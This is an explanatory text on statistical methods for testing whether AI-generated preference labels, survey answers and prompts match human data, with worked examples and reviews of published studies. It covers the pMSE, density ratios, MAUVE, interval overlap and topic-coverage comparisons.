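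A permutation test gives the null value without a formula. The developer shuffles the source marks among the records, refits the classifier, calculates the pMSE, and averages the result over many shuffles. This also works for classifiers with no fixed number of parameters, such as decision trees. Shuffling treats both samples as random, so it suits an independent AI judge better than a fitted synthesiser. In *Assessing, Visualizing and Improving the Utility of Synthetic Data*, Raab, Nowok and Dibben (2021) tested it on data from a correct, fitted synthesiser. The average ratio of observed pMSE to the null value was 0.88 with two variables and 0.64 with six. A null value that was too large for fitted data would explain why these ratios are below 1.

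Raab and colleagues suggest aiming for ratios below 10, and preferably below 3. The running example, at 8.8, would meet the looser limit. With 5,000 records from each source and the same shares, the ratio would be 88, because the expected value shrinks as the samples grow while the real difference stays the same. Snoke and colleagues describe their measures as independent of sample size, but that is true only when the synthesis is correct. The ratio is therefore a fair way to compare two AI judges on equal numbers of records, but a fixed cutoff is a poor way to decide whether a single judge is good enough.

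### What the classifier has to include

Raab and colleagues compared the pMSE with other scores, such as the share of records the classifier identifies correctly, and found nearly all of them correlated above 0.9. The choice of classifier mattered more than the choice of score. Snoke and colleagues had shown why with 8,721 records from the Scottish Health Survey, which they synthesised in three ways. One was to sample each of the 15 variables independently, which destroys every relationship between them.

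| Synthesis | pMSE ratio, variables entered separately | pMSE ratio, with interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Regression models | 1.19 | 1.05 |
| Decision trees | 1.15 | 2.33 |
| Independent sampling | 1.30 | 18.5 |

Without interaction terms, which let the effect of one variable depend on another, the classifier rated the independent samples almost as highly as the others.

The model needs interactions between the label and features of the text when people and an AI judge have labelled the same pairs. The prompts and answers are then identical in both halves of the pooled data, so no text feature can separate the halves by itself. Suppose the cautious answer is the longer one in half the pairs. People choose the cautious answer 60% of the time regardless of length, while the AI judge chooses it 80% of the time when it is the longer answer and 40% when it is the shorter. Both choose it 60% of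 the time overall, so a logistic regression with label and length as separate predictors gives a pMSE of exactly 0. Adding the product of label and length raises the pMSE to 0.011, five times the value in the running example.

The developer should therefore combine the label with whatever might influence a judge, such as topic, tone, length and answer order. Including order would reveal a preference for the second answer, like the one Wedgwood and colleagues found in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

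Shared text also changes the permutation test. Snoke and colleagues warn that shuffling whole records gives the wrong null value when some columns are identical in both datasets, because it treats those columns as if they could vary. A developer can instead swap the human and AI labels at random within each pair. The labels disagreed on 125 of the 500 validation pairs, and swapping them gives an expected pMSE of 0.00014 and a ratio of about 16. The evidence of a difference is stronger than with separate pairs because the 375 agreements add no random variation.

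A decision tree can find interactions between variables that nobody specified in advance. Snoke and colleagues synthesized data on 40,857 Edinburgh households from the 1901 census in three ways, one of which produced impossible values, such as a negative number of relatives. A logistic regression with interactions ranked that synthesis second, but a decision tree ranked it last. However, trees can overfit. If a tree has almost as many branches as there are records, the expected pMSE approaches 0.125. Since the maximum pMSE is 0.25, the ratio of observed to expected pMSE then can't exceed about 2, however bad the synthetic data are. Scoring only records left out of the classifier's training reduces this problem.

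### Finding where the datasets differ

A single score can miss a complete failure in a small group. Suppose 5 of the 500 pairs from each source concern an overdose, people choose the cautious response in all five, the AI judge chooses it in none, and the labels match everywhere else. The pMSE is 0.0025 and the ratio is 3.3, well under 10, when the predictors are the label, the topic and their interaction. The pMSE drops to about 0.00003 if the interaction is left out. On the overdose pairs alone, the pMSE is 0.25, the maximum.

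Raab and colleagues recommend calculating the ratio for each variable separately, then for every pair of variables. In their example, a survey with ten variables, body weight had a ratio of 52.7 and no other variable exceeded 3. They plotted the data and found that the synthesiser had generated too many missing weights. When they moved weight earlier in the sequence of generated variables, its ratio fell to 0.3. A developer could make similar tables of the label by topic, by language and by user type, if the human sample has enough records in each cell.

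Another way to locate differences is to estimate how over- or under-represented each kind of record is. Volker, de Wolf and van Kesteren (2024), in *A Density Ratio Framework for Evaluating the Utility of Synthetic Data*, use the ratio of the two distributions at each point $x$:

$$r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{human}}(x)}{p_{\text{syn}}(x)}$$

A value above 1 means the synthetic data has too few records of that kind, and a value below 1 means it has too many. In the running example, the ratio is 0.60/0.69 = 0.87 for cautious labels and 0.40/0.31 = 1.29 for direct ones. The propensity score contains the same information, since $r = \frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{c}{1-c}$ when the classifier's probabilities $p$ are accurate.

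With many variables, estimating each distribution separately and then dividing would magnify the errors in both. Volker and colleagues estimate the ratio directly. They build a candidate $\hat r$ from smooth bumps centred on some of the records, and choose the heights of the bumps to minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,E_{\text{syn}}\big[\hat r(x)^2\big] - E_{\text{human}}\big[\hat r(x)\big]$$

plus a penalty that discourages extreme heights. Apart from a constant and the penalty, this is half the average squared error of $\hat r$ over the synthetic data. It doesn't contain the unknown true ratio, so they can calculate it from averages over the two samples.

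A simulation study tested whether this method could rank three kinds of synthetic data. The first matched only the means and variances of the real data, the second also matched the correlations, and the third also included the non-linear relationships. With 1,000 records and between 5 and 50 variables, a score based on the density ratio ranked all three correctly in at least 99.5% of simulations. The pMSE ratio did so in 85% to 89% of simulations with decision trees and 17% to 32% with logistic regression, compared with 17% for random guessing. The logistic regression included no interactions, so it had little chance of detecting missing correlations.

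Sample size mattered a great deal. With 100 records, the density-ratio score was right in only 36% to 58% of simulations, while a related method based on each record's nearest neighbours was right in 79% to 93%. Volker and colleagues found that their density-ratio estimates deviated from the true ratio where data was sparse. The density-ratio method is therefore least reliable for rare cases, including the overdose prompts.

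They suggest that analysts can weight records by the density ratio. Counting each cautious AI label as 0.87 of a record and each direct one as 1.29 would restore the 60–40 split. Weighting would not change the labels themselves, so the AI judge's mistakes about which answer people prefer would remain.

### Comparing generated text

When a model writes the prompts or answers, the text itself can differ from human text. A developer can convert each text into an embedding, fit a classifier to the embeddings and calculate the pMSE as before. But the classifier may separate the datasets by style. If the generated answers use more headings and stock phrases, the pMSE could approach 0.25 even though both sets of answers give the same advice. The classifier may also miss differences in advice, because changing "one tablet" to "ten tablets" may hardly change an embedding. To compare judgments, the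 developer can use features that record them, such as whether the answer recommends seeing a doctor. These features don't show whether the generated prompts cover what real users ask.

Style is less of a problem when the AI judge and people choose between the same answers, since the wording is the same in both datasets. A classifier can then use style only if it affects which answer the AI judge or the person chose, and a developer would want to know about that.

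MAUVE, which Krishna Pillutla and colleagues introduced in 2021, compares collections of text without a classifier. It converts every text into an embedding, groups the embeddings into clusters, and calculates what share of the human texts, $P$, and of the generated texts, $Q$, falls in each cluster. It then measures how far $P$ and $Q$ each are from a mixture of the two, $\lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q$. Varying $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 traces a curve, and the area under it, after rescaling, is the score. Scores range from near 0 for collections with almost no overlap to 1 when the shares are identical.

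*Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) compares MAUVE and other text measures on diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it word by word. Researchers usually score these models by generative perplexity, which is low when another language model, typically GPT-2 Large, can easily predict the text. Franca and Tong prove that a generator can minimise this score by producing the scoring model's most probable sequence every time.

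They also built four generators that need no training and produce nonsense. One cycles through the 400 most common word fragments in the same order every time. It had a perplexity of 19.6, better than 11 of the 12 trained generators and close to the 17.1 of real web text. Its MAUVE score was 0.004, while the trained generators scored between 0.31 and 0.93.

Franca and Tong then had nine people compare 35-word openings of texts from the 12 trained generators and from real web pages. After 300 comparisons, they rated each source by how often people preferred it. Their published scores imply that generative perplexity has a rank correlation of about 0.66 with the human ratings, and MAUVE about 0.39. An AI judge, Nemotron 3 Ultra, reached 0.67.

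The gap between 0.66 and 0.39 doesn't show that perplexity is the better measure. With 12 generators, it could easily be chance, and people rated two of the generators above real text. The raters also saw one pair of short passages at a time, so they couldn't notice when a generator kept producing similar texts. Among the trained generators, CoBit-M had the best perplexity and the most repetitive output. It ranked last on MAUVE and ninth with the human raters. An AI judge that scores texts one pair at a time can't notice this repetition either, so Franca and Tong recommend reporting its ratings alongside measures of variety and of distance from real text.

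MAUVE scores depend on sample size. Every trained generator scored higher with 128 texts per side than with 1,024, and on web text one fell from fourth to eighth place as the sample grew, so scores are comparable only at equal sample sizes. The choice of embedding model affects the rankings more than the choice of distance formula. With the same embeddings, MAUVE and three other distances ranked the generators almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.92, but changing the embedding model moved one generator from second place to ninth. This study used free-standing passages. A comparison of answers to prompts would also have to check whether each answer fits its prompt.

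### Whether a good overall score predicts good results

General utility is worth measuring only if it predicts how well the data works in use. *Utility Metrics for Evaluating Synthetic Health Data Generation Methods* (El Emam, 2022) tested six measures of general utility on 30 health datasets of 87 to 44,842 patients. Three methods generated synthetic versions of each dataset: a Bayesian network, a sequence of decision trees, and a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network learns to produce records that another can't distinguish from real ones. Each result is an average over 20 synthetic datasets per method.

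The practical task was to predict a health outcome with logistic regression. For each dataset, El Emam compared the accuracy of predictions from the real and synthetic data, then checked whether the measure had ranked the three methods by how closely the accuracies matched. The study measured accuracy as AUROC, the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate, and as AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall. The table gives Page's L, a statistic that summarises the rankings. With 30 datasets and three methods, L would average 360 for random rankings and equal 420 for perfect ones.

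| Utility measure | L, matching AUROC | L, matching AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Hellinger distance | 398 | 409 |
| Cluster analysis | 396 | 405 |
| Classifier scored on held-out records | 396 | 397 |
| Wasserstein distance | 392 | 403 |
| pMSE | 390 | 394 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 384 | 392 |

All six measures ranked the methods significantly better than chance. The best was the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. El Emam calculated it from a simplified description of each dataset that keeps each variable's distribution and the correlations between variables. Combining the rankings from five of the measures gave 400 and 408, which was no real improvement.

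The order of the measures is less certain than their success as a group. El Emam tested each measure against chance but not against the others. If the rankings were random, L would have a standard deviation of about 8, which is as large as the gap between the Hellinger distance and the pMSE for AUROC. El Emam also chose the three methods to differ widely in quality, which makes them easier to rank than two similar AI judges would be. Because the study averaged over 20 datasets per method, ranking the methods well doesn't guarantee that any one dataset they produce is good enough to use.

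## Do analyses of the synthetic data reach the same conclusions as analyses of human data?

Statisticians use the term specific utility for how closely synthetic data matches human data on one chosen result, such as how much people value caution. General utility doesn't measure this, so they run the same analysis on both datasets and compare the results.

Synthetic data can have poor general utility, meaning that it matches the real distribution badly, and still give accurate results in a specific analysis. The online tutorial *Evaluating privacy and utility of synthetic data* synthesises the growth records of 748 boys with simple regression models and with decision trees. The regression models produced some negative body weights and a divergence of 0.85 between the real and synthetic distributions, compared with 0.005 for the decision trees. But when the tutorial predicts head circumference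 from age, height, weight and region, the data from the regression models gives coefficients that are closer, on average, to those from the real data. That analysis depends only on linear relationships, which the regression models had reproduced.

### Measures of agreement

Suppose a human sample puts the share who prefer caution at 0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.56 to 0.64, and a synthetic sample puts it at 0.64, with an interval of 0.61 to 0.67. Snoke and colleagues compare such results with a standardised difference, the gap between the two estimates in units of the human estimate's standard error:

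$$d = \frac{|\hat\beta_{\text{human}}-\hat\beta_{\text{syn}}|}{\text{SE}(\hat\beta_{\text{human}})}$$

The human standard error here is about 0.02, so $d$ is 1.96.

Another approach is to check whether both datasets lead to the same conclusions. *A Framework for Evaluating the Utility of Data Altered to Protect Confidentiality* (Karr, Kohnen and colleagues, 2006) suggests counting the important, statistically significant relationships that change direction, and the relationships that gain or lose significance. Limiting the first count to significant relationships avoids counting changes like one in the growth records, where the coefficient for weight was −0.013 in the real data and +0.015 in the decision-tree data. With standard errors of about 0.011, neither coefficient is clearly different from zero, so the change of sign means little.

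Karr and colleagues also introduced the most widely used measure, confidence interval overlap. It takes the length that the two intervals share, divides it by the length of each interval, and averages the two fractions. With $L$ and $U$ for the lower and upper ends of the human ($h$) and synthetic ($s$) intervals:

$$J = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\min(U_h,U_s)-\max(L_h,L_s)}{U_h-L_h}+\frac{\min(U_h,U_s)-\max(L_h,L_s)}{U_s-L_s}\right]$$

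In the example the intervals share the stretch from 0.61 to 0.64, so

$$J = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{0.03}{0.08}+\frac{0.03}{0.06}\right] = \frac{0.375+0.5}{2} \approx 0.44$$

Identical intervals score 1 and intervals that only touch score 0. Snoke and colleagues let the score go below 0 when there is a gap between the intervals, so that a small gap scores higher than a large one. If both intervals have the same width, the overlap is $1 - d/3.92$, where $d$ is the standardised difference, so it gives no information beyond $d$.

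Synthetic data can closely reproduce one result from the real data but not another. *Privacy Protection for Youth Risk Behavior Using Bayesian Data Synthesis* (2022) compares real and synthetic answers from a survey of US students. For the share of students who are heterosexual, the real interval was 0.807 to 0.827 and the synthetic one was 0.801 to 0.830, an interval overlap of 0.845. In a regression on the same data, most coefficients had overlaps above 0.885, but the overlap for drug use was only 0.310.

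Averaging overlap across coefficients can hide a failure of this kind. Karr and colleagues therefore also measure joint overlap, which reflects whether all the coefficients together fall in the same region. In one simulation with ten variables, an altered dataset had an average overlap of 0.867 but a joint overlap of 0.106, using versions of both measures with a maximum of 0.95. Joint agreement matters for preference data because a reward model uses everything it has learned each time it scores an answer.

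The overlap score also can't fall below 0.5 when one interval lies entirely inside the other, however wide the outer interval is. In an example from Karr and colleagues, the real interval is 8 to 10, and two altered datasets give intervals of 3 to 15 and −12 to 30. These score 0.58 and 0.52 on the formula above, although the second is almost useless. For this reason *Utility Evaluation* (2026), a course chapter on synthetic data, also recommends the SSO match, the share of results for which the sign and the significance agree and the intervals overlap.

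### How large synthetic samples distort the overlap

Agencies usually release synthetic datasets about the same size as the original. But a developer may have 500 human labels and 50,000 AI labels, and the overlap between their intervals depends heavily on how many of the AI labels are compared. In the running example, people prefer caution in 60% of 500 pairs (an interval of 55.7% to 64.3%), and the AI judge prefers it in 69%.

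| AI labels in the comparison | AI interval | Overlap with the human interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.599 to 0.781 | 0.37 |
| 500 | 0.649 to 0.731 | −0.08 |
| 5,000 | 0.677 to 0.703 | −0.87 |
| 50,000 | 0.686 to 0.694 | −2.90 |

The judge is the same in every row and so is the 9-point error. Only the width of its interval changes.

A large synthetic sample also distorts the overlap score when the results are good. If the AI judge preferred caution in exactly 60% of 50,000 pairs, its narrow interval would fall in the middle of the human interval, and the overlap would be 0.55. A judge that preferred caution in 63.5% of pairs would also score 0.55, and one at 65% would score −0.19. With so many AI labels, the score does little more than show whether the AI estimate falls inside the human interval.

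That test is easier to pass with less human data. With 50 human labels instead of 500, the human interval would run from 0.46 to 0.74, and the judge that scored −2.90 would score 0.51. The standardised difference ignores the size of the AI sample but still depends on the size of the human sample, so it would fall from 4.1 to 1.3.

A developer who wants to compare several judges by overlap should therefore give each the same number of pairs. To decide whether one judge is good enough, estimating the difference itself is more useful. In the running example, the judge chose caution where the person chose directness on 85 of the 500 shared pairs, and the reverse happened on 40. The judge therefore chose caution 9 percentage points more often than the person, with a 95% interval of about 4.7 to 13.3 points. The developer can compare this range with the largest acceptable error.

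### Which analyses to compare for preference data

The first analysis to run compares how often each kind of answer, such as the cautious one, is chosen in the human and synthetic data, because these shares determine the average score gap that a reward model learns between the kinds of answer. Even when the shares match, the reasons for the choices can differ, and a regression of the choices on features of the answers can reveal that.

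The regression is closely related to a reward model. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features $f_k$, such as an answer's length, how much it hedges and whether it refuses. The Bradley-Terry formula then becomes

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k \beta_k\,\big[f_k(x,y_1)-f_k(x,y_2)\big]\Big)$$

This is a logistic regression of the choice on the differences between the two answers' features. Each coefficient $\beta_k$ is how much one more unit of feature $k$ adds to the reward. A real reward model is a neural network and can learn more complicated patterns, but if the regression on the AI labels gives length a high coefficient, the reward model will probably also learn to reward length.

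In the earlier example, length sways only the AI judge, which chooses the cautious answer 80% of the time when that answer is longer and 40% when it is shorter. People choose it 60% of the time either way. The results below use 500 pairs from each source.

| Result | Human labels | AI labels | Standardised difference | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share choosing caution | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 1.00 |
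| Reward for caution | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.78 |
| Reward for being the longer answer | 0.00 | 0.90 | 9.8 | −1.37 |

Training a language model on the AI labels would reward length almost twice as much as caution, whereas training it on the human labels would not reward length at all.

The features have to go into one regression because hedging makes answers longer, and a regression on hedging alone would attribute some of the effect of length to hedging. Rare features also need care. If only 20 of the 500 pairs compare a refusal with a substantive answer, and people split evenly on them, the human estimate of the reward for refusing is uncertain by about 0.9 in either direction. Almost any AI judge would then have an interval that overlaps the human one. That overlap reflects the shortage of human data and is no evidence that the judge treats refusals as people do.

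Running the same regression separately for each group of annotators shows whose preferences the AI labels resemble. If 80% of younger people and 40% of older people prefer caution, as in the earlier example of two equal groups, the reward for caution is 1.39 in the younger group's labels, −0.41 in the older group's and 0.41 in the pooled labels. An AI judge that picks caution 60% of the time matches the pooled figure but neither group's. A reward model trained on its labels would favor caution in answers to older users, though most of them don't prefer it. A reward model trained on the pooled human labels would do the same unless the user's age was one of its inputs. So if the AI labels don't match the separate groups, the developer also has to ask whether the pooled human labels were the right target.

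The last comparison is the split on contested pairs, where a substantial minority of people disagree with the majority. It shows whether a reward model would learn a slight preference or an overwhelming one. The developer needs several human labels per pair, and should use one set of annotators to identify the contested pairs and another to measure the split. If 90% of people prefer one of the answers, three randomly chosen people will still disagree among themselves 27% of the time. A set of pairs chosen because three annotators disagreed will therefore include many that aren't contested, and those annotators' labels will exaggerate the division.

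### Evidence from simulated surveys

Most published comparisons of this kind use simulated survey answers instead of preference labels. In an early test, political scientists gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo the profiles of 7,530 people from the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies and had it rate social and political groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) as each person might. Every average rating was within one standard deviation of the human average. But when the researchers regressed the ratings on personal characteristics, 48% of the coefficients differed significantly from the human ones. Of those, 32% (about 15% of all coefficients) had the opposite sign.

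*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026) reports a broader comparison with newer models, based on a 2024 Eurobarometer survey of attitudes to AI in the 27 EU countries. Four models (GPT-4.1 mini, Grok 4.1 Fast, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) each received a description of every respondent and answered the attitude questions as that person might. The descriptions included people's exposure to AI at work but none of the answers the models had to produce. The researchers averaged the answers into scores from 1 to 4 for general attitudes (10,935 people), the expected effects of AI on work (12,583 people), and specific uses of AI at work, such as monitoring and automated dismissal (also 12,583 people).

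The study distinguishes three kinds of validity. Predictive validity is how closely synthetic answers match the same person's real answers. Distributional validity is how closely they match the average, spread and shape of the real answers. Substantive validity is how closely they reproduce relationships in the real answers, such as differences between age groups. The table shows results for two models, on general attitudes and on workplace uses.

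| Measure | Claude, general | Claude, uses | GPT, general | GPT, uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the same person's score | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Error in the average score | +0.07 | −0.26 | −0.02 | −0.27 |
| Spread of scores (real spread = 1) | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Correlation of age-group averages | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Spread between age groups (real = 1) | 1.29 | 0.61 | 1.41 | 0.52 |
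| Spread between education groups (real = 1) | 1.06 | 1.33 | 1.80 | 2.42 |
| Correlation of country averages | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| Rank correlation of predictors | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.58 |

No model was best on everything. Claude had the smallest prediction errors of the four on all three scores, but its answers varied too little. GPT came closest to the real distribution of general attitudes. A random forest, a statistical method trained on other respondents' real answers, predicted individuals better than any of the language models, with a correlation of 0.52 for general attitudes. But its predictions had less than half the real spread, because it predicts close to the average for each type of person.

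D'Ecclesiis and colleagues find the substantive results the most encouraging, and the models usually put age and education groups in the right order. The size of the differences was much less reliable. On general attitudes, Grok's education groups were 3.4 times as far apart as the real ones, even though its group averages had a correlation of 0.98 with the real averages. An analyst using Grok's data would correctly identify which education group is more favourable to AI but greatly overestimate the difference. Training a reward model is more like estimating the difference than identifying the order, since the sizes of the model's coefficients determine how it trades one feature against another.

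The rank correlations in the last row reflect how much each characteristic matters, but not the direction of its association with attitudes. The researchers ranked the predictors by removing each one from a regression and recording how much the prediction error rose, so two datasets could have the same ranking but opposite signs. The rankings also differed. Exposure to AI at work was the strongest predictor of real attitudes to workplace uses, but only the fourth strongest in Claude's answers.

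In *AI Contextual Measurement for Recovering Individual and Group-Level Effects*, Jiang, Wang and Wu (2026) took four items from a 2022 survey of Chinese families: computer use, foreign-language use, weekly hours and management duties. A language model estimated each person's answer to one item from other information about them. They then regressed job satisfaction on the person's own value and the average in their occupation, once with the real answers and once with the estimates, and compared the coefficients. The table gives some of the coefficients, with standard errors in brackets, and the overlaps they imply.

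| Coefficient | Real answers | AI estimates | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own weekly hours | −0.135 (0.016) | −0.136 (0.017) | 0.97 |
| Occupation's average computer use | 0.084 (0.031) | 0.031 (0.030) | 0.56 |
| Own weekly hours, with all four items withheld | −0.138 (0.016) | −0.094 (0.017) | 0.32 |

When only one item was missing, all 24 coefficients (three for each of four items under two prompts) had the same sign as those from the real answers. By the published standard errors, four of the 24 changed between significant and not significant. One of the four was for average computer use, where a researcher with only the AI estimates would have found no clear effect, even though the overlap of 0.56 looks acceptable.

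The good results depended on the information the model received about each person. To estimate weekly hours, it received details of night shifts, weekend work and on-call duties. When it received only occupation and basic demographics, the correlation between estimated and real hours fell from about 0.9 to roughly zero. Even a milder test, withholding all four items at once, shrank the coefficient for hours by about a third.

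This study also differs from preference data because the AI estimate was a predictor in the regression, whereas an AI preference label is the outcome. Random errors in a predictor usually pull its coefficient towards zero. Errors in the outcome can create a false effect if they depend on the features in the regression, as they did for length in the example above. The ChatGPT and Eurobarometer tests are closer to preference data in this respect, and they showed larger distortions.

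### What if nobody knows the later uses?

One can check specific utility only for the analyses one thinks of. Volker and colleagues point out that good agreement on one analysis doesn't imply good agreement on another, and that an agency seldom knows what its users will do with the data. Karr and colleagues saw this in their simulations. When they left important predictors out of the regression, some of the altered datasets gave results very different from the original ones.

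The objection applies to preference data too. A neural reward model can pick up any pattern in the text, including ones the developer never listed. An AI judge could treat length, hedging and refusals as people do but still differ from them on, say, whether an answer should recommend a particular brand of medicine.

But a developer is in a better position than a statistical agency, because the developer usually knows what the labels are for. Karr and colleagues argue that even an agency can tell that some analyses are more likely than others. Many more people will want to predict income from age than age from income. The reasonable course is to test the data for its intended use and claim no more than the tests support, which is what fit-for-purpose testing means here. (Volker and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for basic first checks such as comparing one variable at a time.)

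D'Ecclesiis and colleagues take this approach and do not combine their measures into a single score. By their figures, GPT's answers could replace the real ones to estimate only the average general attitude, where the error was 0.02 points, but they would be poor for comparing education groups because they exaggerate those differences by 80%. Claude's answers would be better for that comparison and worse for the average.

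Similarly, preference labels that reward refusals as much as human labels do, but overvalue length, might be suitable for training a filter against harmful answers but not for training an assistant's general style. The developer should choose the analyses, and the largest acceptable difference on each, before seeing the results, to avoid the temptation to report only the comparisons that went well. A general measure such as the pMSE can still flag differences that the chosen analyses don't cover, and Snoke and colleagues recommend using general and specific measures together.

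### Tuning the synthesiser to pass

Once a developer has chosen which analyses to compare, they can easily adjust the AI judge's prompt until the synthetic and human results agree. Raab and colleagues warn against this in *Assessing, visualizing and improving the utility of synthetic data*. If a synthesiser is built to reproduce the results of one model, that model will fit the synthetic data well even if it fits the real data badly. An analyst who examines the model's errors on the synthetic data will then miss a problem that the real data would have revealed.

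Suppose people choose the longer answer 60% of the time when it is slightly longer and 40% of the time when it is much longer, and the two cases are equally common. Overall they choose the longer answer half the time, so a regression with a single term for being longer gives that term a coefficient of zero. The developer finds that the AI judge favours longer answers and rewrites its prompt until its coefficient is also zero. The judge now ignores length. The two coefficients match, but the AI labels no longer contain people's dislike of much longer answers, and they give no sign that it is missing.

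It can be hard to tell whether a change to synthetic data corrects a real fault or tunes the data toward an expected result. Jiang and colleagues had a language model estimate how much autonomy each worker had, which the survey hadn't asked about. At first the estimates had almost no relationship with job satisfaction. The researchers found that the model had relied almost entirely on one answer about flexible hours, with a correlation of 0.955 under one prompt. They tried several alternatives and removed that answer from the prompt, after which the coefficient for a worker's own autonomy rose from 0.003 to 0.047. They had good reasons for the change, since many people with flexible hours were self-employed with little job security, and the first version had ranked pump operators among the most autonomous workers. But they looked for a fault because the regression had shown almost no effect,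 and they had no survey answers about autonomy to check the new estimates against.

A developer can get such a check by setting aside some human labels before adjusting the judge and using them only once the prompt is final. The final comparison should also include analyses that were not used in the adjustment. In the length example, comparing the choices separately for slightly longer and much longer answers would have revealed the difference. Held-out labels alone would not have, because the single coefficient would still have been zero in both datasets.

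## How can generated instructions and demonstrations be checked?

A developer can compare the generated prompts, as a collection, with requests that people have really sent, and ask people to review a sample of the generated answers. To check a preference label, the developer can ask people to judge the same pair of answers, but instruction data has no such human counterpart. If a model invents a patient who asks whether to split a tablet, there is no real patient's message to compare it with. Even when the prompt is real, people could have written many good answers besides the generated one.

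### Where generated prompts come from

How prompts are generated limits what they can cover. *Self-Instruct* started from seed tasks that a few researchers and their labmates wrote, so their interests shaped the generated tasks.

Instead of seed tasks, Yin and colleagues use personas, short descriptions of people taken from Persona Hub, a collection other researchers built automatically from web text. The model writes one prompt as each person. With personas, 0.7% of the prompts were repeats, compared with 45.7% without them. But variety within a dataset is a weak test. *Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting* (2025) reports that persona-based prompts had a less varied vocabulary than human-written ones on every measure, and that adding detail to the personas made no noticeable difference.

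A third method needs no seeds or personas. Chat models learn from text in which special markers show where the user's turn begins and ends. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 only the marker that opens the user's turn. The model continued with a plausible user message, which the researchers then sent back as an ordinary prompt to get an answer. Repeating this produced 3 million examples from the 8-billion-parameter model and 1 million from the 70-billion-parameter one. The researchers suspect that the model retains the distribution of instructions from its training. If so, the prompts resemble its developer's private training data, which may differ from what users ask.

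Xu and colleagues mapped the embeddings of 10,000 prompts from each dataset in two dimensions to show that Magpie's prompts were diverse. Magpie's prompts covered the areas of three other datasets, but those were all synthetic too. Such a map also can't show rare requests. A safety classifier labeled 0.004% of the Magpie dataset used for the map as suicide and self-harm, so a sample of 10,000 prompts would contain fewer than one on average.

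### Comparison with real conversations

*WildChat* is a common reference for what people ask chatbots. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT to anyone who agreed to have their chats released, and collected about a million conversations from April 2023 to April 2024. They compared *WildChat* with five other datasets. In the table, tokens are words or parts of words, and the last column gives the share of user messages that the same OpenAI moderation tool flagged, for example as sexual or violent.

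| Dataset | Source of the prompts | Languages | Average tokens per user message | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | A model | 1 | 20 | 0.01% |
| Dolly | Experts asked to write examples | 1 | 110 | 0.00% |
| Open Assistant | Volunteers asked to contribute | 11 | 33 | 0.53% |
| ShareGPT | Users who shared their chats | 41 | 94 | 0.16% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Users of a free chat service | 65 | 70 | 3.08% |
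| WildChat | Users of a free chat service | 68 | 296 | 6.05% |

Alpaca contains almost no sensitive requests, but Dolly, which people wrote, contains equally few. People asked to write example prompts are in a different situation from people who need an answer, so human authorship alone doesn't make prompts realistic.

The real collections also differ from one another, since users of different services may want different things. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring chat logs, revealed a cluster of requests for image-generation prompts in WildChat and a cluster about chemistry in LMSYS-Chat-1M. People who agree to share their chats may also differ from other users, as *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) notes. A developer of a health service would do better to use the service's own logs, if users have consented.

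The dataset card for *WildChat-4.8M-Full* (2025), an update with 4.7 million conversations, recommends a version without the toxic ones for most purposes. But a developer couldn't use that version to find out which sensitive requests the synthetic data lacks.

Synthetic queries can match real ones in average length but still differ in how their lengths are distributed. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) compares three synthetic query sets with 1,000 real queries from a Danish search system. One set averaged 6.5 words, close to the real average of 7.0, but only 0.2% of its queries were a single word, compared with 8.8% of the real ones. In chat, synthetic data can instead have too few long messages. The longest message in a real WildChat conversation averaged 252 words, compared with 137 to 182 for the simulated users in *Controllable User Simulation* (2026).

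### Finding the topics that are missing

*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) contains one of the clearest comparisons of generated and human questions by topic. The questions were for testing a university chatbot that retrieves documents, but the same method can be used on alignment data. Google's Gemini Notebook generated 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents, and 89 surveyed students supplied 322 questions that they had recently needed answered.

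The researchers sorted the students' questions into categories and fixed the list of categories before applying it to the generated questions. The order matters because categories drawn from the generated questions can't include a topic that the generator missed.

| Category | Students' questions | Generated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Class schedule | 27.0% | 8.3% |
| Academic calendar | 7.5% | 0% |
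| Internships | 2.2% | 9.7% |
| Thesis procedures | 1.2% | 6.3% |

The calendar was among the documents, and it was the right source for a quarter of the student questions that a single document could answer. The generator still wrote no question in that category.

To summarise the gap, Kucia and Gawlik use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With $P$ and $Q$ for the two sets of category shares, and $H$ for entropy in bits, it is

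$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = H\!\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(P)+H(Q)}{2}$$

The score is 0 when two sets have identical category shares and 1 when they have no category in common. The generated and real questions scored 0.203. To see how much of this difference a small sample could explain, the researchers compared random subsets of 165 generated questions with the full generated set, and the score was only 0.016. Those subsets covered 93% of the categories found in all 1,851 generated questions. Generating more questions covered more documents but added almost no new topics.

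Comparing two groups of real users gives a better idea of what a good score would be. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) pairs each WildChat conversation with one by a different user who had a similar goal. Even a perfect simulation can't be expected to diverge from real users less than those two sets diverge from each other.

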